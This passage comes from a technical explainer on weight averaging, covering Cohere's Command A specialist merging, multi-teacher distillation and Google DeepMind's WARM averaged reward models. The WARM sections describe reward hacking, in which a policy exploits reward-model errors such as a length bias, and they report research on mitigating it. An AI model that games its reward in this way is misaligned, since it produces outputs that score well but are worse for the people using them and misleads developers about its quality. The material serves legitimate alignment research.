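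The researchers also merged pairs of mixture-of-experts models. Among tuned versions of Llama 4 Scout, the best merged pair scored 61.72% on BFCL, compared with 58.51% for the best single model. Among six tuned versions of a Qwen3 model, the best pair scored 68.48% and the best single model 67.68%. Six versions make 15 possible pairs, so the best pair's 0.8-point lead could easily be luck.

A final analysis of individual tasks found that the 70B soup solved about 97% of the tasks that each of its ingredients could solve, and 32 of the 380 that all three failed. In one of those 32, a user asked for exhibitions in "the upcoming month". All three ingredients entered "upcoming" as the name of the month, while the soup correctly left the field blank. Almost any additional model would solve a few tasks that three others had failed, so these successes are weak evidence of a new ability. The 97%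 figure is more informative, because it indicates that merging destroyed little of what the ingredients could do.

### Disclosure

Maiti and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a soup should disclose that it is one and describe the procedure in detail. Their main reason is that an undisclosed merge could mislead interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Some of this research traces important behaviour to a handful of weights or internal signals, and averaging could blur these in ways that a researcher unaware of the merge would misread. They also recommend testing every soup for safety and bias, even if its component models have passed, and advise against mixing safety-trained models with uncensored ones.

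By this standard, Meta disclosed little about averaging in Llama 3, though it did confirm that averaging took place. (Google's reports on its Gemma models, covered later, describe the averaging of policies.) Closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and publish system cards, which mostly cover a model's abilities, risks and safety test results. If a card doesn't mention averaging, that is very weak evidence about whether the developer used it.

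How weak silence is as evidence against averaging depends on how often developers that average their models would mention it. Suppose an outsider starts with a 50% probability that a developer averages its models, and one in ten such developers would disclose this in a system card. A card that doesn't mention averaging would then lower the probability only to 47%. If nine in ten would disclose it, the probability would fall to 9%. The first assumption seems closer to the truth, since even Meta's long and detailed technical report covers the post-training averages in a single sentence.

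Users also can't detect averaging by running a model, since a soup runs like any other. Even public weights wouldn't normally reveal it, because nothing marks a set of numbers as an average. An outsider would also need the weights that were averaged, and could then recompute the average and compare it with the released weights.

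## Merging specialist models into one: Cohere's Command A

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, averaged models it had trained for different jobs, whereas Meta averaged versions of a model that all had the same job. The result, Command A, has 111 billion weights, handles 23 languages and runs on two GPUs. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes the work as the first large-scale attempt to combine several specialists trained in parallel, with merging as a central step.

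### Six specialists, merged twice

Cohere's post-training alternated between work on one model and work on six:

1. Tune the base model to follow instructions.
2. Copy this model six times and give each copy SFT in one domain: code, mathematics, safety, multilingual use, retrieval-augmented generation (answering from documents that the model looks up, along with other tool use), and general tasks with long documents.
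3. Merge the six specialists.
4. Copy the merged model six times and train the copies further in the same domains, this time on responses with scores or preference judgments.
5. Merge these six.
6. "Polish" the merged model with more training.

In step 4, the code specialist's reward depended partly on the share of unit tests its programs passed, while the safety and multilingual specialists learned from preference pairs. Cohere calls the model produced in step 5 an RL soup, but most of the specialists' training in step 4 used fixed sets of responses rather than responses the model wrote during training.

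Cohere split the work mainly for practical reasons. Programs can generate and check mathematics and code problems in large numbers, but safety and document work depend more on human annotators. A single run would have needed one data mixture and one set of hyperparameters for all these areas. With separate specialists, each team could choose its own data and training method and work at its own pace.

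The merge is a weighted average of six models, as described in the first section. Cohere searched for the shares by hand. When a merged model was weak in one domain, the team raised the share of that domain's specialist. It also tried small changes to every share in the best merge so far. Raising a specialist's share usually improved performance in its domain, but since the shares must sum to 1, it also lowered the other shares, and the damage to other domains was much harder to predict. Spherical interpolation and methods based on task vectors brought no significant improvement.

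Testing a merged model takes much more computation than averaging the weights. Cohere used about 500 metrics to guide the final model. On the grid that Maiti and colleagues used for their Soup Of Category Experts, six specialists allow 126 combinations of shares, so testing every combination on every metric would produce about 63,000 scores. Most research on merging assumes a fixed set of models and one or a few metrics. Cohere could also change the models, and it put much of its effort into retraining specialists so that they would merge well.

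Some of the specialists were themselves averages of several models. For code, the team trained several SFT models with different random seeds and averaged the best two or three, which consistently gave a better starting point for further training. Averaging seeds helped the multilingual specialist slightly after SFT but not after preference training. Cohere also found that training on short texts damaged a specialist's ability to use long ones, and that averaging the specialist with the model it came from recovered much of it.

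These nested averages are easy to track because a plain average of averages is still a plain average. If a code specialist averaged from two equally weighted seeds has a share of 0.2 in the merge, each seed has a share of 0.1.

### Dilution and interference

Souping near-identical runs mostly removes noise, but specialists are useful because of what they don't share. Write τᵢ for the task vector of specialist i, measured from the common starting weights w₀. Because the shares sum to 1, the merge is

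A = w₀ + a₁τ₁ + a₂τ₂ + … + a₆τ₆

With equal shares, any change that only one specialist made keeps a sixth of its size.

The effect of merging can be illustrated with a model that has two weights, x and y, both starting at 0. The loss on code is (x − 1)²/2 and the loss on mathematics is (y − 1)²/2, so each begins at 0.5. Training a code specialist moves the model to (1, 0), and training a mathematics specialist moves it to (0, 1). At their average, (0.5, 0.5), both losses are 0.125, so the merged model keeps three quarters of each specialist's gain. With six skills that each depend on a different weight, averaging the six specialists equally moves each weight only to 1/6. Each loss is then about 0.35, and the merged model keeps about 31% of each gain.

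This is dilution, and adding the full task vectors instead of averaging them would fix it here. Interference is harder to fix. Suppose the loss on safety is (x + 1)²/2, which is lowest at x = −1, while the loss on code is still lowest at x = 1. Averaging the code and safety specialists gives x = 0, where both losses are back at 0.5, and adding their task vectors gives the same result. Between −1 and 1, any change in x that lowers one loss raises the other.

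Real specialists have billions of weights and can usually accommodate two skills without a direct conflict. They also share much of what they learn, and a model may not need the whole of a task vector, as the half-way mixes of WiSE-FT showed. Still, Cohere found that specialists sometimes damaged one another in the merge, which it calls "collisions". To find them, the team left out one specialist at a time and looked for abilities that improved in its absence. (Some improvement is expected in any case, because leaving one out raises the shares of the rest.)

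Several of Cohere's choices made the specialists more compatible at some cost to their individual performance:

- Every specialist started from the same instruction-following model. Some of them use special tokens, for example to call tools, and other specialists would otherwise have had untrained weights for these tokens. Taking those weights only from the specialists that had trained them worked less well than giving all of them a common, if rougher, version.
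- Each specialist's training data included a little from the other domains.
- The teams kept the style and formatting of shared data consistent, because even small differences could cause collisions.

The highest-scoring specialist wasn't always the best one to merge. With some merging methods, the strongest mathematics model made the combined model worse. The team therefore tested mathematics candidates by first merging them with instruction-following models, and chose among those that did well in the trial merge.

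### What the merge lost and what polishing recovered

Cohere reports that merging lowered scores by 1.8% on average relative to the specialists, and that the great majority of metrics stayed within 2.5% of the best specialist's score, with some improving. Merging preserved performance best in document-based work and general ability, and worst in code. Mathematics scores mostly stayed within a few percentage points of the specialist's.

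Two opposing biases affect the 1.8% figure. Cohere measured the drop on the metrics it had tracked while choosing the shares, which favours the merge. But it compared the merge with the best specialist on each metric, which favours the specialists because the highest of several scores is partly luck.

The size of the drop also doesn't show how much of the specialist training survived. A 1.8% fall takes a score of 80 to about 78.6. If specialist training had raised that score from 70, the merge kept about 86% of the gain, but only about 28% if it had raised it from 78.

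At this model size, large changes in a specialist's share of the merge moved scores in its domain by only 2 to 3%, and very few candidate merges failed badly at anything. Averaged weights are unlikely to land exactly at a minimum of the loss, but a short run of SFT on the merged model, with a learning rate 10 to 20 times lower than usual, brought many metrics to or above the specialists' level.

Polishing was a longer version of this repair. Cohere first had the model write four responses to each prompt and fine-tuned it on the response that a reward model scored highest. It then alternated between training on fixed preference pairs and reinforcement learning on new responses, until human preference scores stopped rising. Alternating made training more stable because one method often corrected a regression that the other had caused.

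To measure the effect, human annotators compared responses from Command A and OpenAI's GPT-4o without knowing which was which. The table shows the share of comparisons that Command A won, with ties counting as half a win.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Merged model before polishing (%) | Final model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 350 | 43.2 | 50.4 |
| Reasoning | 150 | 41.4 | 51.4 |
| Code | 300 | 30.0 | 46.8 |

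If the two evaluations were independent samples, the standard error of the gain would be about 4 points on general and code prompts and 6 points on reasoning prompts. Only the code gain is clearly too large to be due to chance, but gains on all three sets make a real improvement likely.

Not all of this improvement was recovery from damage done by merging, because polishing also taught the model to write in ways people prefer, which none of the specialists had learned across all domains. An unmerged model might have gained as much. Cohere found that polishing also had the biggest effect on safe and helpful behaviour, even though one of the six specialists was devoted to safety. The merged model was therefore more a good starting point for further training than a finished model.

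Cohere's results are strong evidence that specialists trained from the same starting model can be merged into one set of weights with a modest loss in performance. They are weaker evidence that merging is the best way to build such a model, because Cohere's figures compare the merged model with its specialists rather than with a single model trained on all six domains using the same amount of computation.

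### Long and short reasoning in Kimi k1.5

Three months before Cohere's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used merging for a narrower purpose: to shorten a model's reasoning. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, which improves accuracy on hard problems but makes every response longer and more expensive. Moonshot averaged the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-answer model equally, with no further training (Kimi Team, *Kimi k1.5*, 2025).

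They tested this against three methods that do require training:

- Sample several responses to each question and fine-tune the model on the shortest correct one.
- Use DPO with the shortest correct response as the chosen one and longer responses as the rejected ones.
- Add a second phase of reinforcement learning that penalises length.

Merging shortened responses with little compute, but reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy for the number of tokens used. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 60.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition with an average of 3,272 tokens per response. Kimi Team plotted the merged model's results but didn't print the numbers. According to *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of ways to shorten reasoning, the merged model used tokens more efficiently than the long-reasoning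 model with minimal loss of accuracy.

This is an easier task for averaging than Cohere's, because length varies along a scale and the developer wants a model half-way between long and short. Cohere wanted one model that was good at both code and safety. The survey still describes later work in which merging had trouble producing long reasoning in models with 1.5 billion weights, and in which it was hard to shorten the reasoning of models with 14 or 32 billion weights without losing accuracy.

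Merging can be unstable when the models' weights are too far apart. *Ada-R1* (2025), which presents a method for choosing between long and short reasoning, found that existing short-answer models had moved too far from their base models to merge stably with long-reasoning ones, and that they also used different prompt templates. Its short-answer model was instead made by fine-tuning the long-reasoning model on a small number of short examples, which kept the two close. Cohere's shared instruction model served the same purpose.

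### Distilling several specialists into one student

In 2026 several developers trained specialists much as Cohere had, but combined them through distillation, training a student model to reproduce the specialists' behaviour. The student's weights come from training rather than from a formula applied to the specialists' weights.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek combined specialist models for V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion weights. DeepSeek trained each specialist with SFT and then reinforcement learning in its own domain, then distilled more than ten of them into one student. Distillation replaced the previous generation's round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks.

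The method is called on-policy distillation, because the student learns from its own responses. The student answers a prompt, a teacher computes how probable it finds each possible next token at every point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For teachers E₁ to Eₙ, the loss is

loss = a₁·KL(student, E₁) + a₂·KL(student, E₂) + … + aₙ·KL(student, Eₙ)

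where each a is a developer's choice of how much that teacher counts. At one position in the text, the KL divergence is

KL(student, E) = sum over all tokens t of p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

where p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. Suppose that only two tokens are possible. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives the first 0.9 and the second 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be zero if the two agreed.

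A version that takes less computation uses only the token the student wrote. In the example, this gives −0.59 if the student wrote the first token and 1.61 if it wrote the second. The mean of the two is still 0.51, but each estimate is far from it. DeepSeek found that these noisy estimates often made training unstable, so it used the full set of probabilities. *Motif 3* (2026), a paper on another language model, describes distilling seven specialists with the single-token version, even though the team's software could handle the full one. The student started from a general SFT model.

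DeepSeek says it uses distillation because this largely avoids the performance loss common in weight merging and mixed reinforcement learning. The company gives no scores for this comparison, and Cohere's average loss of 1.8% was small. However, the two companies' specialists may not be comparable. DeepSeek trained some of its specialists to reason at very different lengths, with different penalties and response formats, which could make them harder to average.

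Other developers give reasons for training each domain separately that would apply equally to merging. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), which covers a small model with four teachers, argues that reinforcement learning on all domains together produces competing updates, while training on one domain after another makes the outcome depend on the order. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that the developers could train and evaluate their two specialists, one for reasoning and multi-step tasks and one for helpfulness and safety, before combining them.

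Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a simpler way to combine three specialists into a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion weights. One specialist covered science, mathematics and competitive coding, another covered multi-step coding and tool use, and the third covered helpfulness and safety. The team collected the specialists' responses, filtered them, and used them for ordinary SFT, so the resulting model learned from finished texts rather than from probabilities computed on its own writing.

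*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes distilling twelve specialists on-policy, calls training on teachers' responses the naive route. It argues that a student that makes a small mistake has to continue from a text no teacher would have written, which its training didn't cover, so errors can build up over a long response. Microsoft's recipe may suffer less from this than the argument implies, because a light round of reinforcement learning after the SFT gave the model practice on its own responses. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a study of on-policy distillation, also cites evidence that training on correct teacher responses recovers most of the specialists' gain when they are close to the student.

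| Model | Specialists | What the combined model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Command A | 6 | Weighted average of the specialists' weights, then further training |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than 10 | Teachers' full probabilities on the student's own responses |
| Solar Open 2 | 12 | Teachers' full probabilities on the student's own responses |
| Beam | 2 | Teachers' full probabilities on the student's own responses |
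| Motif 3 | 7 | Teachers' probability for each token the student wrote |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 3 | Specialists' filtered responses, then light reinforcement learning |

### Costs and risks

Merging takes much less compute to try than distillation. Six copies of Command A take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and averaging them requires no training. If the result is weak in one domain, the developer can change each model's share of the average and test again, whereas changing the balance between teachers in distillation requires more training.

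On-policy distillation also requires access to the teachers throughout training. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes teachers with 250 billion weights each. At two bytes per weight, twelve of them take up about six terabytes. They would not all fit on the GPUs, so the developers kept them in ordinary memory and loaded whichever one a prompt required. The teachers' outputs also take up a lot of storage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a teacher produces a billion probabilities for a response of 10,000 tokens. DeepSeek instead saved the much smaller output of each teacher's last internal layer and recomputed the probabilities as needed to train the student.

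Distillation, on the other hand, places fewer constraints on the specialists. Merging requires them to have the same architecture and weights that are close enough to average. Distillation requires only a shared vocabulary when the student matches the specialists' probabilities token by token, and not even that when it trains on their finished responses. Developers can therefore put a specialist through a long run of reinforcement learning without worrying about how far its weights have moved.

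Distilling specialists into one model still requires balancing their skills. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) distilled specialists into Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, sending each prompt to the teacher for its domain. The student did no better than one taught by the best single specialist, and it gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. Feedback from the instruction-following teacher varied several times more than feedback from the mathematics teacher, so it dominated the updates. Rescaling each teacher's feedback by its spread helped, mainly by reducing the instruction-following teacher's influence. Fixed weights for the teachers, close to those calculated from the spread, worked about as well. Choosing these weights is much like choosing each model's share in a merge, except that a developer sees the result only after training.

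Microsoft AI also had to balance its training data. Science and coding made up 56% of the examples but 89% of the tokens, because the responses were so long, while helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the examples and only 2% of the tokens. Microsoft AI found that it needed to balance the number of examples, and that the uneven token counts did no harm in practice. In the reinforcement learning that followed, performance on complex reasoning slowly declined unless the team kept some science and coding problems in the mix.

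A student can also lose abilities that none of its teachers cover. *Branch and Consolidate* describes how NVIDIA dealt with this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier checkpoint of the student as an extra teacher for those areas. Cohere dealt with a similar problem on long documents by averaging a specialist with the model it came from.

Merging and distillation also work together. On-policy distillation trains a student only on responses it writes itself, so a student that rarely writes anything like its teachers' responses learns slowly. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merges specialists in areas such as science, reading text in images and operating software, then uses the merged model as the student and the specialists as its teachers. *Branch and Consolidate* takes the same approach and reports that merging first increases the overlap between student and teachers. It also uses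 a frozen copy of the merged model as an extra teacher to limit how far the student drifts from its starting point. Unlike distillation alone, starting from a merge requires specialists with a shared architecture and compatible weights, but those specialists can reteach any skill that the merge dilutes.

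## Averaged reward models: Google DeepMind's WARM

Cohere used a reward model to polish Command A, as most developers do when they apply reinforcement learning to open-ended requests. Errors in the reward model's scores can then end up in the policy. In January 2024, *WARM* ("weight averaged reward models"), by Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed reducing these errors by averaging the weights of several reward models. Meta's averaged reward models for Llama 3 followed six months later.

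### Learning scores from preferences

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer, which gives one number for a whole response instead of a probability for each possible next token. It learns from prompts that each come with two responses and a label saying which one an annotator preferred. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r is the model's score and σ is the function from the DPO loss, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley–Terry loss. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 that the probability of one item beating another is σ of the difference between their scores. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Only the difference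 counts, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

The labels contain many errors and disagreements. Ramé and colleagues cite 72.6% agreement among the annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human preferences. Tired or hurried annotators tend to fall back on simple cues such as length, politeness or bullet points. A reward model can lower its loss by learning these cues or by memorising individual wrong labels. Language models now often supply the labels, which saves money but introduces other errors. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still trains reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss, and handles noisy data by weighting some examples more than others.

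### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to raise its score from a reward model, including by exploiting the reward model's errors. If the reward model scores long answers slightly too high, the policy learns to pad its answers. The score keeps rising, while the quality as people would judge it rises at first and then falls. This problem is called reward hacking or reward overoptimization.

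Errors matter even when a developer only uses the scores to pick a response, because the top score is partly luck, as with the highest-scoring of several merges. If the responses are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the top score is too high by about 1.4 standard deviations with eight responses and 3.2 with a thousand. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit that doesn't require the responses to be equally good. If large errors are sufficiently rare, and leaving aside any error that is the same for every response to a prompt, the expected overstatement is at most

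√(2v × log K)

where K is the number of responses and v is a bound on the spread of the errors, equal to their variance if they are normally distributed. Averaging several reward models is a way of making v smaller.

Training a policy is riskier than picking from a fixed set, because the policy changes what it writes. It can drift towards responses unlike any in the preference data, where nobody has checked the reward model. The usual defence is a penalty for moving away from the SFT model:

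training reward = r(response) − γ × log(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability of the response under the policy and p₀ is its probability under the SFT model. The average of log(p / p₀) over the policy's responses is the KL divergence of the policy from the SFT model. A large γ keeps the policy close to the SFT model it started from but limits how much it can improve.

Developers can also use an ensemble of reward models and average their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argued for this approach, and WARM treats it as the baseline to beat. The drawback of any ensemble is that it takes more compute to run. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2025) found that an ensemble of four small reward models took 4.04 times as long to score a batch as a single one.

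### The WARM recipe

WARM replaces the ensemble with a model soup:

1. Take an SFT model and give it a last layer that outputs a score. Train only this layer at first, with the other weights frozen, and use the same trained layer in every run. Starting from a random last layer could distort the rest of the network early in training and push the runs apart.
2. Train several reward models on the same preference pairs, with the pairs in a different order each time. Vary the learning rate (the team used 0.00001, 0.00004 and 0.0001) and the dropout rate, which is the share of internal signals that training switches off at random (5% or 10%).
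3. For more variety, start the runs from different checkpoints of a single SFT run. The team took theirs after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps.
4. Average the weights of the resulting reward models equally.

Ramé and colleagues call step 3 Baklava, after the diamond-shaped pastry, because the runs branch off from one path and meet again in the average. Baklava loosens the rule that the ingredients of a soup share a starting model, since they share only the pre-trained model and part of an SFT run. The runs still have to stay close enough to average, so their settings vary only mildly. Starting from a checkpoint too early in SFT would also make a reward model much less accurate.

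For the main experiments, the team trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy and averaged the best two, the best six or all ten. Adding models from best to worst worked better than adding them in random order. The team didn't try a greedy soup but suspected it would work even better.

All the experiments used TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts for models to summarise. The reward models were small versions of Google's PaLM. A much larger version, PaLM-L, supplied the preference labels after reasoning about each pair of summaries in both orders. Earlier work had found that PaLM-L's labels agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with one another. To measure accuracy under distribution shift, the team collected 92,000 new pairs of summaries from other models and counted how often the reward model gave the preferred summary the higher score.

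Averaging the weights of two reward models gave higher accuracy on these pairs than the mean of their individual accuracies, and usually matched or slightly exceeded an ensemble of the two. The gains were small, and every accuracy in the team's plots for pairs of models lies between about 75.8% and 76.5%. The gains were larger when the runs varied more, as when they used different learning rates or SFT checkpoints rather than only a different data order.

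The team gained less from averaging reward models from steps 8,000 and 10,000 of the same training run than from averaging models from separate runs. They explain that early checkpoints are less accurate, while late ones are too similar for averaging to cancel much of their error. In pre-training, a high learning rate keeps the checkpoints less similar.

### Why averaging might dilute bad labels

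Izmailov and colleagues' argument explains why the averaged model and the ensemble score similarly when the models being averaged have similar weights. The averaged model sometimes did better than the ensemble on unfamiliar data, and Ramé and colleagues suggest this is because it depends less on what only a few of the runs learned.

The WARM paper's argument uses a simplified model with two layers. The first layer detects features of the text, and the second turns them into a score. For a given feature, f = 1 if a run learns it and f = 0 if it doesn't. Each layer multiplies the feature by f, so its contribution to the score is f × f, which equals f.

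Let p be the probability that a run learns the feature. An ensemble of very many runs averages their scores, so the feature's strength is the mean of f, which is p. Averaging the weights instead makes both layers' factors equal to p, so the feature's strength is p².

| Share of runs that learn the feature | Strength in the ensemble | Strength in the averaged model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
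| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Features that help predict preferences in general should appear in most runs. Features that let a model memorise a particular wrong label should differ from run to run, so averaging the weights nearly removes them, while an ensemble keeps them in proportion to how often they occur.

The argument makes severe simplifications by assuming that features never overlap, that each is either fully learned or absent, and that the number of runs is infinite. With L layers instead of two, the same reasoning gives a strength of pᴸ. In a network with 30 layers, a feature that 90% of runs learned would keep only about 4% of its strength, which is hard to reconcile with how closely averaged models and ensembles agree in practice. The argument is more useful for predicting which features lose strength than how much they lose.

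Averaging also weakens whatever only a few runs learn, so a subtle but real mark of quality would shrink as much as a memorised mistake. Cohere faced the same dilution when it merged specialists.

### The test with swapped labels

To test the argument, the team swapped the labels on 25% of the training pairs, so that the worse summary counted as the preferred one. They then trained pairs of reward models on this data and compared averaging each pair's weights with ensembling the two models.

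On the swapped pairs, "accuracy" is the rate at which a model reproduces the wrong label. In the main example, the models and their combinations reproduced roughly 45% to 49% of the wrong labels. They were right on about 77% of unseen pairs, so without memorisation they would have reproduced only about 23% of the wrong labels. The averaged model reproduced fewer than the ensemble, as the argument implies.

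The averaged model was also slightly worse than the ensemble on training pairs with correct labels, which suggests that it had memorised less of the training data overall. It was as good or better on unseen pairs from the same source, and better on pairs from other models. Ramé and colleagues describe it as "far better" on the pairs from other models, but all the accuracies in the main example lie within about one percentage point of each other, so the difference in memorisation is the clearer result.

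Random swaps are also the errors that averaging should handle best. They follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them one by one, and each run memorises a different selection. An annotator who always prefers the longer summary, however, makes errors that follow a pattern every run can learn.

### Picking the best summary

The team first used the reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N summaries of each post and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. One policy wrote eight summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and another wrote 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts.

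A larger PaLM reward model and PaLM-L independently judged the summaries that each reward model chose. The larger reward model, which had different pre-training and was 80.1% accurate on the shifted pairs, gave each summary a score called the control reward. By this score, the average of two models chose better summaries than an ensemble of the same two or either model alone, and the average of six did better still. PaLM-L compared summaries side by side and rated WARM's choices better than randomly picked ones up to 92.5% of the time. No other reward model's choices beat those of the six-model average.

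Accuracy was an unreliable way to choose a single reward model. For one policy, the second most accurate model picked better summaries than the most accurate one. Averaging the two models removes the need to choose between them.

### Training a policy with 2, 6 and 10 averaged models

The team tested the reward models harder by using them to train policies with reinforcement learning for thousands of steps, with a KL penalty throughout. The control reward rose at first and later collapsed, as expected from reward hacking. The policy reached a higher control reward with the average of two reward models than with either model alone or with their ensemble, and the ensemble still led to early hacking. Averaging six models raised the control reward further and delayed the collapse.

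Averaging all ten reward models delayed it again, but the best policy was no better than with six. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because the four extra models were the least accurate. Another possible reason is that the models made similar errors, which averaging more of them would do little to cancel.

The best policy was trained for 3,500 steps with the average of six reward models. PaLM-L preferred its summaries to those of the SFT model 99.8% of the time, and to those of a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. The 79.4% figure, which appears in the paper's abstract, compares the two policies at chosen points in training that are 500 steps apart. However, WARM's lead didn't depend on choosing one particular step, as policies trained with averaged reward models beat the same opponent over a wide range of steps.

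The judge matters more, because PaLM-L also supplied the labels for the reward models. The win rate therefore measures how well each policy satisfied the preferences its reward model was trained to predict. This makes it a good test for reward hacking, since it can reveal a policy that earns high rewards but loses PaLM-L's comparisons. But if PaLM-L is biased, for example toward certain phrases, a policy that learned the bias would win more often. People might have preferred WARM's summaries by a smaller or larger margin.

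Another limitation is that the team tried ensembles of only two models, to save computation. The results therefore support averaging weights over averaging scores when there are two reward models, but they don't show that averaging the weights of six beats an ensemble of six.

The best KL penalty coefficient, γ, was also lower with WARM than with a single reward model, because the policy could move further from its starting point before its quality fell. Using a γ tuned for a single reward model could therefore hide some of WARM's benefit.

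### Errors that all the runs share

If every reward model overrates long summaries, so does their average. Ramé and colleagues give this example, and by their two-layer argument, averaging would make the bias stronger relative to useful features that only some runs learn. A length bias that every run learns keeps its full strength of 1, while a useful feature that half of the runs learn falls to 0.5 in an ensemble and 0.25 in the averaged model. The bias then counts for twice as much as the feature in the ensemble and four times as much in the averaged model.

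A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors limit the gain. If J reward models have errors with the same variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their mean error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With no correlation, averaging six models cuts the variance to a sixth. When ρ = 0.5, the variance falls only to 58%, the same reduction as from 1.7 independent models. Ten models are then equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never gives a larger reduction than two independent models would. The formula describes ensembles, so it applies to averaged weights only to the extent that they behave like ensembles.

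A developer also cannot find a shared error by comparing the models' scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that six models that all overrate a response by one point give the same scores as six accurate models would give a response one point better. To detect the error, the developer needs outside evidence, such as human judgments or a test with a known answer.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had already found these limits in ensembles, which reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pre-trained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. WARM can't use separately pre-trained models, since their weights generally can't be averaged. Baklava varies only the SFT checkpoint from which each reward model starts. An ensemble can also lower the reward when its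 members disagree, which an averaged model can't do because it gives only one score.

More recent reward models still share weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public ones, with 0.6 billion to 20 billion weights, on pairs of a good response and one written to exploit typical reward model errors. The models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. The largest did worse than several smaller ones on most types of exploit. On a type called hedge stripping, one model chose the good response only 21% of the time and a model from another family only 40%, so even models from different developers can have the same weakness.

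### Later comparisons

The widest later test of WARM is in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival method. The method limits reward hacking by penalising an internal change in the policy's last layer that tends to accompany it. The paper compares the resulting policy with policies trained in other ways, using Llama 3 8B for dialogue and summarisation and GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows the share of comparisons each alternative won against this policy, counting ties as half a win. All the alternatives lost overall, but a higher share means a stronger policy.

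| Method | Helpfulness (%) | Harmlessness (%) | AlpacaFarm instructions (%) | TL;DR summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 15.5 | 16.0 | 22.0 | 23.5 |
| Single reward model with KL penalty | 26.0 | 37.5 | 34.5 | 30.5 |
| Ensemble, mean score | 22.5 | 22.5 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 33.5 | 25.0 | 39.0 | 31.0 |
| Ensemble, mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 25.5 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 42.0 |
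| WARM | 27.5 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 40.0 |

WARM beat the single reward model and the ordinary ensemble on all four sets, which supports the original findings with a different model, judge and set of tasks. But its mean over the four sets is 32.4%, compared with 32.1% for a single reward model with a KL penalty and about 32% for each of the two more cautious ensembles. These comparisons are indirect, since GPT-4 never compared WARM's responses with those of the alternatives. The KL penalty requires only one reward model. It can also be combined with WARM, as in Google DeepMind's experiments, where WARM beat single reward models that had the same penalty.

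Fu and Xue also used WARM as a baseline for their own method, which turns parts of one reward model into eight experts, trains them together on preferences, and then averages them into a model of the original size. They tested it in reinforcement learning with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. The versions that used four or six of the seven optional experts at a time generally led to better policies than WARM or an ensemble of four, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. However, the WARM baseline averaged only three models, which differed in their learning rates. The reward models were also weak, because a single one agreed with people's choices on a helpfulness test just 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The result is only weak evidence about WARM with larger models, but it suggests that averaging can also work inside a single reward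 model.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) averaged pairs of reward models trained with different random seeds. Averaging improved ordinary reward models only marginally, but it helped more with models that rated several attributes of a response and sampled their scores. *DogeRM* (2024) used merging to give a reward model knowledge it lacked. Averaging a reward model with a language model tuned on mathematics improved its judgments of mathematical answers.

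Small differences in accuracy, like those between WARM and single reward models, are a poor guide to the quality of the resulting policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. That experiment kept the best checkpoint from each reinforcement learning run, so it would have missed most of the benefit of delaying a collapse. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes three reward models that did about equally well in best-of-N selection, but two of them soon led to reward hacking when used to train policies. Reinforcement learning is therefore the more informative test of an averaged reward model.

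Developers can also reduce label noise by cleaning the preference data. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a reward model trained only on the more reliable preference pairs led to a better policy than one trained on all the pairs. Unlike averaging, cleaning the data can remove a bias that every run would otherwise learn.

### Rewards that a program can check

Since WARM appeared, developers have moved much of reinforcement learning to tasks where a mechanical check, such as running the tests for a piece of code, can replace the reward model. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces this approach, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out that the approach removes the stage of training a reward model. This also removes the memorised labels and length biases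 that WARM tries to reduce.

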